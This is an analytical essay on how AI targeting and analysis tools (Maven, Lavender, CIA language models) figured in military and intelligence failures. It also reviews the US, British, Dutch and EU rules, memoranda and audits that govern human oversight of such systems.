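US commanders used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

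The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, but would not give their names, described an accumulation of smaller mistakes and missed opportunities. They said that information about the site was out of date, the order for a massive assault left little time to finalise the targets, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians, and people had relied too much on AI.

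Satellite pictures showed a playground and walls that separated the school from the compound. According to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a report by Bloomberg, explains how AI may have contributed to the strike. Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected the system to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, so they may have assumed the information was sound when it gave no warning. That would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made.

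Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. If Maven was designed only to display and sort what the database contained, the staff expected it to do something it was not built for. Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and Zee News reports that the tool has already found some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, at least by then, but it might not have caught the mistake at Minab.

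Another account gives the software a smaller role in the failure. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, July 2026) relayed CNN's report, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If so, the failure was partly one of under-trust, since people disregarded a correct warning. The two accounts are compatible if the warnings covered only the age of the data and staff expected Maven to detect errors in it. They may also refer to different software, or one may be mistaken.

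The number of articles about the inquiry makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also summarises Bloomberg, and the details in the Los Angeles Times closely match Bloomberg's, so all these reports are best treated as one account. The earlier reporting is more independent. In March, a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said an initial investigation pointed to an intelligence error.

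On 23 October the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believed a person had made the final decision. It also says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school as a target. Both claims can be true, and neither establishes what the person looked at before approving the strike. A log of the files that staff opened, if one exists, would help to settle that question.

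Minab bears on two fears from 2016, that people would trust machines too much and that speed would leave no time for review. Weinbaum's scenario involved a race to respond to an incoming attack, but here the United States chose when to begin, and the building could not move. Commanders may have wanted to hit many targets before Iran could react, but spending an extra hour on one old database entry would probably have done little harm.

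Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how the campaign would have gone without AI. Planners using the same database by hand might have made the same mistake. They might also have selected fewer targets and spent longer on each. Only one error is known among more than 1,000 targets, but the true error rate may be higher, because a missile that destroys an empty warehouse instead of an ammunition store attracts much less attention than one that hits a school.

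### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports from Israel make stronger claims about how little people checked the AI's output. In April 2024 the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They had earlier reported on the Gospel, which marks buildings to bomb. Common Dreams reports that the Gospel could generate dozens of targets in a day, and The Conversation quotes the claim that it did so "almost automatically".

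Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience of these systems gave the accounts of Lavender, according to the investigation's opening, which iSideWith reposted. In the extract that Longreads (2024) published, one officer says that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They knew that Lavender made what the article calls "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases, but the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen him.

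Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, reports that Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. If 10 per cent were errors, an army could call the program accurate even though it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Among Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, that would be a false alarm rate of about 0.17 per cent, almost the same as the 0.18 per cent that the NSA measured for SKYNET. But most of SKYNET's alarms would have been false, while most of Lavender's were correct, if the reported figures are right, because militants were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

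The reported review could have caught very few of these errors. Checking a target's sex is quick, but it detects a mistake only if the program has marked a woman, so it misses male civilians. A short check can be useful, as in Scharre's example of the operator who confirms that an incoming object is a rocket, but it has to test the fact most likely to be wrong, which here was whether the man was a militant.

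Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At half an hour each, it would take one person more than nine years. A hundred analysts could finish that longer review in five weeks, so it was possible, but it would have required many more people or a shorter list.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that its computers' output is only advisory and that people make the important decisions about targets, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's reporting, adds that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, but denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviews targets carefully before a strike.

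The two sides may disagree less about procedure than it appears. Officers who approve targets after 20 seconds have still formally made the decisions, but such short reviews would contradict the statement that the military reviews targets carefully. Records of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a target could show which account is right, but the military has not released any.

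The six officers had direct experience, so their accounts are better evidence than a rumour. But readers can't judge their motives or tell whether other units worked in the same way, and the reported approval for using Lavender's lists so freely applied to the early stages of the war. The Guardian's coverage adds less confirmation than it seems to, because +972 shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The error rate is also hard to interpret, because the army would have needed some way of deciding who really was a militant, and a loose definition would have made the program look more accurate.

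If the accounts are true, they are the clearest real-world case of the over-trust that the Defense Science Board feared, and they show that an organisation can cause it. The officers knew the machine made errors, so they may not have believed it, but their army had approved a procedure that didn't require them to check its output.

### The missed warning of 7 October 2023

Some commentators also blame technology for Israel's failure to anticipate Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. In February 2025 the Israeli army published findings from its own investigation, blaming a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). DW reports that the inquiry also criticised the policy of managing the conflict with Hamas rather than resolving it, and the mistaken assessment of Hamas's capabilities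 and intentions.

The evidence that reliance on technology contributed is weaker. A summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025) lists over-reliance on technological surveillance among the army's findings. DW quotes a military correspondent who said Israel's leaders had become "addicted" to intelligence from sophisticated technology, but this is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

Surveillance technology also differs from AI: listening devices, cameras and phone intercepts collect the material that analysts or software then interpret. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes a failure to collect that material. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, had for years concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and chosen not to track lower-ranking commanders. On the day of the attack, thousands of attackers' phones and radios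 operated inside Israel for hours, but military intelligence had no data on their location for analysts or software to interpret.

At other times the army had the right information and people dismissed it. In 2022 a non-commissioned officer in military intelligence, known as V, warned her unit that Hamas was planning a broad attack on southern Israel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. IDA prints an email in which she told senior intelligence officers that Hamas forces had practised the plan and would know how to carry it out when the order came. She compared her message to a blast of the shofar, the ram's horn that is blown as an alarm in the Bible. There is no public evidence that a machine's output had contradicted her warning.

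The failure of 7 October resembles that of 1973 more than any of the scenarios of 2016. The Center for Israel Education notes that the commission on the 1973 war also found that Israel had underestimated its enemies, missed warning signs and was not ready. In *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, Jones and Pinfold consider over-reliance on technical intelligence but give more weight to the agencies' deference to wrong assumptions in the prime minister's office. Better software might not have helped, because leaders who dismissed an analyst's warning could also have dismissed one generated by a computer.

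Experts who do blame technology argue that it displaced human skills. Miri Eisin, a retired intelligence colonel, told The Christian Science Monitor that AI translation does not convey a speaker's tone, emotion or context. She also warned that an agency that cuts skilled staff needs a long time to replace them. Her argument is plausible, and losing those staff would make a program's errors harder to catch, because fewer people could recognise them. But she does not identify any conversation that software mistranslated before the attack.

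The army's inquiries vary in quality. Ynet reports that a later review of 25 of them rated nine as thorough, 11 as partial and five as unfit to learn from. The inquiry into coordination among intelligence units, including Unit 8200, was rated partial. The one into the night before the attack was among the five worst, so the evidence about that night is weaker. Yehoshua's *October 7 was not an accident* reports a complaint by Unit 8200's commander that the investigation did not ask the most important questions. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, although he had already accepted responsibility and resigned.

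Reliance on technical collection is a reported finding, and experts consider it one of several causes. It has also been alleged that analysts trusted an AI system that failed to warn them, but nobody has published an example so far. A wider inquiry could examine this allegation, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was still resisting one in February 2025.

### Language models at work

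The systems in these reports mostly identify people, objects and places, but by 2026 agencies were also using language models to write. In April, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these tools will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and pick out material and trends for analysts to examine. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

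Busy policymakers are most likely to read a report's key judgements, and drafting these is hard to separate from thinking. An analyst who starts with the model's wording may adjust it without asking whether she would have reached the same conclusion. The software might catch a confused statement of probability when it checks the draft against the agency's standards, but the check would not be independent if the same model wrote the draft.

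Ellis also announced that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that nobody was involved in writing it, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Government Executive says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Even if nobody helped write the report, someone may have reviewed it before anyone relied on it.

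The CIA has not disclosed what the report was about, who read it or whether it contained errors. Without knowing the subject, readers cannot tell whether the program did roughly what the article in *Studies in Intelligence* proposed in 2015, such as summarising measurements from a missile test, or work that the article described as unsuitable for automation, such as judging whether a government meant to go to war. The agency's figure of 300 AI projects is no more informative, because it includes tasks such as translation and does not show how often analysts use any of the projects.

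Armed forces also use language models, and Maven Smart System has used Anthropic's Claude. A former Pentagon official told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS cites, that such models can look for patterns in thousands of objects detected by other AI and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. If the detection model labels the wrong building, the language model can repeat the error in a confident sentence, and an analyst who reads only that sentence will not see which building was marked.

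It is unclear how much Claude contributed to the strikes on Iran. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas CSIS credits Maven as a whole with helping to strike more than 1,000. The published accounts of Minab do not show that a language model made the error there, so it is not a documented case of a language model misleading an analyst.

Analysts who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong may soon have to learn the mistakes of a different model. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. The Defense Science Board worried about systems that change after testing because they keep learning.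 A contract dispute can also change the system analysts rely on, and do so abruptly, since a replacement model may make different mistakes.

The CIA's leaders are more worried about moving slowly. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director, John Ratcliffe, said no approach to new technology is free of risk and the agency can't wait for one. He may be right that waiting does harm. But the agency can correct course only when someone notices a mistake, and if nobody compares a report with its sources, an invented meeting in it could go unnoticed for years.

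## Rules, responsibilities and audits since 2016

An agency can correct its mistakes only if someone is responsible for noticing them. In 2016 Weinbaum complained that nobody in the US intelligence agencies had that responsibility. She wanted standards for assessing the risks of AI, someone responsible for the assessments, and someone with the authority to stop a system. Governments have since written rules on all three, but it also matters whether those rules are binding and who can check that people follow them.

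### The weapons directive she held up as a model

Weinbaum took as her model the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. She read it as requiring that an operator be able to intervene at any time. The 2012 text contains no such general requirement, although it calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule could therefore allow a commander to exercise her judgement before launch, by studying the area and the likely targets, even if she cannot call the weapon back.

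The directive does include a procedure that comes close to Weinbaum's third demand. Senior officials must review any weapon outside the exempt categories before engineers develop it and again before troops receive it, and they can reject it. They must be satisfied that it will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended must break off or request new instructions. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

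The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It kept the phrase about human judgement, added its ethical principles for AI, and required weapons to stay within the commander's intended area as well as the intended time. Both versions apply only to weapons. A program that warned the president of an attack would fall outside the directive even if the Pentagon ran it, so copying the text into rules for intelligence work would not have solved the problem in Weinbaum's scenario.

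People still disagree about what the directive's main term means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update. President Trump had ordered one the month before, due by 3 September 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), warns clients that the update could radically change the American approach. Outsiders can check only the 2023 version until a revised text is public.

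### Standards for assessing risk

In 2020 the U.S. Intelligence Community issued its own guidance, the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. Its six commitments include obeying the law, tempering a machine's guidance with human judgement, and limiting an adversary's chances to influence the machine. The principles are "general norms" and do not change any law.

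The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) turns the principles into dozens of questions for people who buy, build or use AI. A team should first ask whether it could do the job at lower risk without AI. It should then choose suitable measures of performance and consider how false alarms and misses would affect the mission and the people under investigation. Teams must test every system for accuracy before using it. They should also ask whether they have protected it against adversaries and whether its output could create a harmful feedback loop. Once a system is in use, they should check whether the data still resemble the training data, and record which version was running at any given time.

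Under the framework, the amount of human judgement depends on the assessed risk. A person might check a result before analysts use it, or only before the agency passes it on. The framework also raises the possibility that adding an accountable person will introduce new biases. Many rules on human review do not address this problem.

Teams should use methods that people can understand "to the extent practicable" and mark output as coming from AI. They should also be ready for a policymaker who asks, "How do you know this?" The experiments on explanations suggest that a link to the source document would often answer this better than a paragraph of the model's reasoning.

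The framework's introduction describes it as a guide and "not a checklist". This is reasonable, since a program that transcribes radio broadcasts doesn't need the safeguards of one that sends alerts to embassies. But a team that used the guide as intended could still ask what false alarm rate it would tolerate, write down 10 per cent and go ahead. At that rate, the program that screens 10,000 troop movements a year would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

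ODNI's *Analytic Standards* bind the agencies and cover a finished report whether a person or a program drafted it, so an invented source would violate them. However, they were written for human reasoning and set no error rate for software.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, was more worried about delay. Its *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* summarises the intelligence chapter of its final report, published in March 2021. The commission urged the agencies to run all available information through AI before any analyst reviewed it, and to distribute their products at machine speed, in formats that other agencies' systems could take in and use "without manual intervention". Eventually, a continuous pipeline of learning systems would carry out all-source analysis.

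The Commission warned that sensors were multiplying and that the volume and variety of their data threatened to overwhelm analysts. Capabilities that only intelligence agencies once had were spreading around the world, and adversaries who adopted AI quickly could make US agencies easier to deceive. In a war with a technologically advanced opponent, faster warning would allow faster countermeasures. The Commission therefore wanted officials to weigh the technical risks of new software against the operational risk of falling behind. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* likewise argues that inaction can be riskier than action, and that the agencies need a flexible way to assess the risks of both.

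When there is more material than people can read, it is hard to avoid processing everything by machine first. The Commission also kept a role for human judgement, since the software would prepare the most important items for review. The main danger is that analysts never see what the software ranks low. Distributing material without a manual step would also link agencies tightly, and each might mistake the others' copies of a mistranslated call for confirmation.

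### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. According to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, the memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than to private companies. A framework issued with it turned several of the 2020 questions into requirements.

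The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from taking people out of the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. That rule was in force when American missiles hit the school in Minab in February 2026. The published accounts don't establish that anyone used AI for such an estimate, so they don't show whether the Pentagon broke the rule.

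Another rule barred agencies from distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. The CIA announced its first AI-generated report in April 2026, while the rule still applied. It is not publicly known whether that report carried a warning. The agency might have argued that a report drawn from human sources was not based solely on AI output, even if AI had written every sentence.

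The framework allowed other risky uses under stricter conditions. These "high-impact" uses included relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, as happened to a journalist in the NSA's SKYNET slides. An agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and have it evaluated by people who had not built it. It also had to train operators, guard against over-reliance and make clear who was accountable for decisions based on the output. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards if they would seriously impede critical operations.

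These rules lasted less than two years. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which covers the framework. Under NSPM-11, agencies must adopt AI faster, but their AI systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. JASON had found deep learning weak in this respect.

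NSPM-11 orders training in what AI can and cannot do, but it doesn't mention over-reliance or require a warning on reports that come only from AI. These duties could return in the more detailed rules it commissions. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to write a policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September. Trump re-established the committee that June, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

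That policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI, train its operators, and stop using a system that does not meet the minimum standards, unless an official grants a waiver. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due a month later. The replacement rules do not appear to be public, and NSPM-11 allows agencies to classify some of them.

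Experts disagree about how much has changed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift towards adopting AI first and governing it later. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights.

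Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Horowitz emphasises the principle, shared by both memoranda, that people remain accountable for what AI does. But only the rules that Trump rescinded contained a specific duty to prevent over-reliance.

### Someone responsible

Under the 2020 framework, teams should identify the accountable person, check whether that person knows about the role, and decide how to hand it over to someone else. They should also decide whom to involve in unresolved disputes about the AI's output. This is the closest the framework comes to addressing Weinbaum's question about an analyst who disagrees with the computer, though it leaves agencies to work out the answer they need.

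Agencies have since created posts for this work, so Weinbaum's complaint that nobody had the job is out of date, at least on paper. Vinh Nguyen, the other author of the assessment of NSPM-11, was the first chief responsible AI officer at the NSA. In December 2022, Congress passed a law ordering the director of national intelligence to set policies for acquiring and using AI. The 2024 framework required agencies to have chief AI officers, and intelligence directive 505 of January 2025 dealt with managing AI across the agencies.

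A chief AI officer may have trouble judging an AI tool's risks impartially, because the same official is usually expected to promote AI. Suppose she has promised her director that analysts will have a new summarising tool by January, and tests in December show that its summaries sometimes include meetings that never happened. Delaying the tool would protect the analysts but break her promise. A safety official with no adoption target would find the decision easier, but she might be too cautious, since nobody would blame her for intelligence that analysts missed without the tool.

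NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable. They have the power to act, which a junior ethics officer may lack. But the CIA has about 300 AI projects, and its director is unlikely to know the false alarm rate of a particular classifier.

The sentence on accountability also leaves a gap, because it refers back to obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. Read literally, it makes the head of an agency accountable for unlawful spying on Americans, but it is less clear who is accountable for a false warning of war. A separate heading assigns testing and reliability to the "national security enterprise" as a whole.

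Horowitz thinks human accountability is the right approach but doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce it. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements into law and to fund independent evaluation. A law would be harder to change than NSM-25, which a new president could cancel with a signature.

### Authority to stop a system

Under the 2020 framework, teams should determine who would receive a complaint that a system no longer meets the ethical standards, and whether that person could "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". This matches Weinbaum's third demand almost exactly, except that she wanted an official to have that authority, while the framework only requires teams to check whether one does.

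The 2024 framework gave officials firmer grounds to stop a system, because they could point to a ban the project violated or a safeguard it lacked. NSPM-11 defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. Agency heads can presumably still shut down a system they distrust, but no public record shows how often they have done so.

Developers have tried to set contractual limits on the use of their models. Anthropic defended its ban on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for them, while the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Under NSPM-11, agencies must now ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant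 exceptions of up to a year.

Courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company's products, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on safety, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its systems and contracts.

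The majority's reasoning matters for any agency that relies on an outside model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed an overseas military operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". The dissenting judge replied that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly built in safety limits.

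Anthropic feared that a weapon would act when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon feared that a system would refuse when it was needed. An intelligence agency could face such a refusal if a model declined to translate a conversation about bomb-making. The agency could test for refusals in advance, but it might not think of every topic.

A developer is also an awkward substitute for the official Weinbaum wanted. It knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, but it is unelected and may not be able to see classified work. Nguyen points out that the dispute has not settled whether the laboratory, the president, the courts or Congress may set the limits.

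The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026 under which the companies would police themselves. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The auditors would examine the companies, so they might find a faulty model but not an analyst who trusts it too much.

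### Britain, the Netherlands and the European Union

Britain has gone further than the United States in naming officials responsible for military AI. Since 2024, each main part of its Ministry of Defence has had to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports publicly on these officers' work, although the ministry is reporting on itself.

British intelligence agencies answer to outsiders with access to secrets. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how they intercept, keep and search private communications, and his inspectors can examine their records. This oversight is mainly concerned with intrusion into people's privacy. An inspector would have a clear breach to report if an analyst had searched someone's messages without authority, but might have no reason to object if the search was lawful and a program summarised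 the messages wrongly.

The Data Protection Act 2018 applies to the agencies' decisions as well. It generally forbids them from basing a decision that significantly affects a person solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include decisions the law authorises. The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 similarly forbids the Dutch services from taking measures against a person solely because of automated data analysis. An independent review committee has access to the services' files and publishes what it can of its findings.

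These laws address the danger that an agency acts against someone because of a score. Their weak point is the word "solely", because a person has taken part in the decision even if an officer spends only 20 seconds checking that a target is a man, as Israeli officers described. A court or a review committee might rule that such a check doesn't count, but it would first have to learn how long the officer took.

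The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI in Europe, excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a police force used the same program as an intelligence agency to investigate burglaries, the Act could apply to that use and might require the police, but not the agency, to test the program and keep records.

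The table compares the main rules, with their status in autumn 2026.

| Rule | Failure it mainly addresses | Does it bind? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analytic Standards* | Reports with invented or badly supported claims | Yes, all US intelligence agencies | Reviewers inside the agencies; ODNI |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that exceed a commander's intent | Yes, but only the Pentagon, and with waivers | Senior Pentagon officials; Congress |
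| 2020 principles and framework | Untested errors; nobody responsible | No | The agency itself |
| National Security Commission's proposals | Overloaded analysts; late warnings | No | Congress could ask about progress |
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Over-reliance; unlabelled AI reports; mistaken suspects | Bound agencies until June 2026 | Agency officials; the White House |
| NSPM-11 | Unreliable systems; suppliers that switch them off | Yes, but creates no right to sue | Heads of agencies; the White House |
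| Developers' contract limits | Uses for which a model is too unreliable | Only if the agency accepts them | The developer, if it can see the use; courts |
| White House accord | Careless development | No | Auditors of the companies |
| British and Dutch limits on automated decisions | Action based on a score alone | Yes, with exceptions in Britain | Independent overseers with access to secrets |
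| EU AI Act | None in national security | Excludes it | Nobody, for these uses |

### What auditors found

The best public check on practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It has looked mostly at the Pentagon. GAO made a recommendation in an earlier review of the Pentagon's AI strategy, and later considered it met because the 2023 strategy and its instructions included GAO's own principles for accountable AI. That judgment was based on the wording of the documents. Another GAO review covered 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, but concentrated on how the agencies bought the systems and shared what they learned.

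On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of whether Pentagon AI projects follow the department's guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different project. The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. GAO compared them with a 2021 Pentagon memo, whose six tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The director of the review pointed out that a memo has less force than a departmental instruction.

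Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said they had identified risks in using the systems in operations, an encouraging sign that someone had looked for them. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Monitoring matters because the software's accuracy can fall as the world changes. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still have had time to arrange monitoring.

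Ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. The officials were also describing their own work, so an inspection might have found worse results.

GAO's finding of a staff shortage doesn't depend on a sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI, but only three were filled in February 2026, and the department was unlikely to hire more. If those three people did nothing but review projects, each would have over 100 to cover, with about two working days a year for each. Officials told GAO that more access to such expertise would help them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties of the office overseeing the work and deal with the shortage, and the Pentagon agreed.

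None of this shows how the CIA or the NSA checks a language model's summaries. The agencies' inspectors general can see classified systems, but they often have to classify their own reports too. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the NSA planned to begin setting up a mission centre for AI in October 2026 and have its new structure fully working by January 2027. An inspector who visited then could pick 100 recent AI-assisted reports at random, compare them with their sources, and ask who had the authority to withdraw the software if too many were wrong. She could publish the error rate and who held that authority without revealing the reports' contents.
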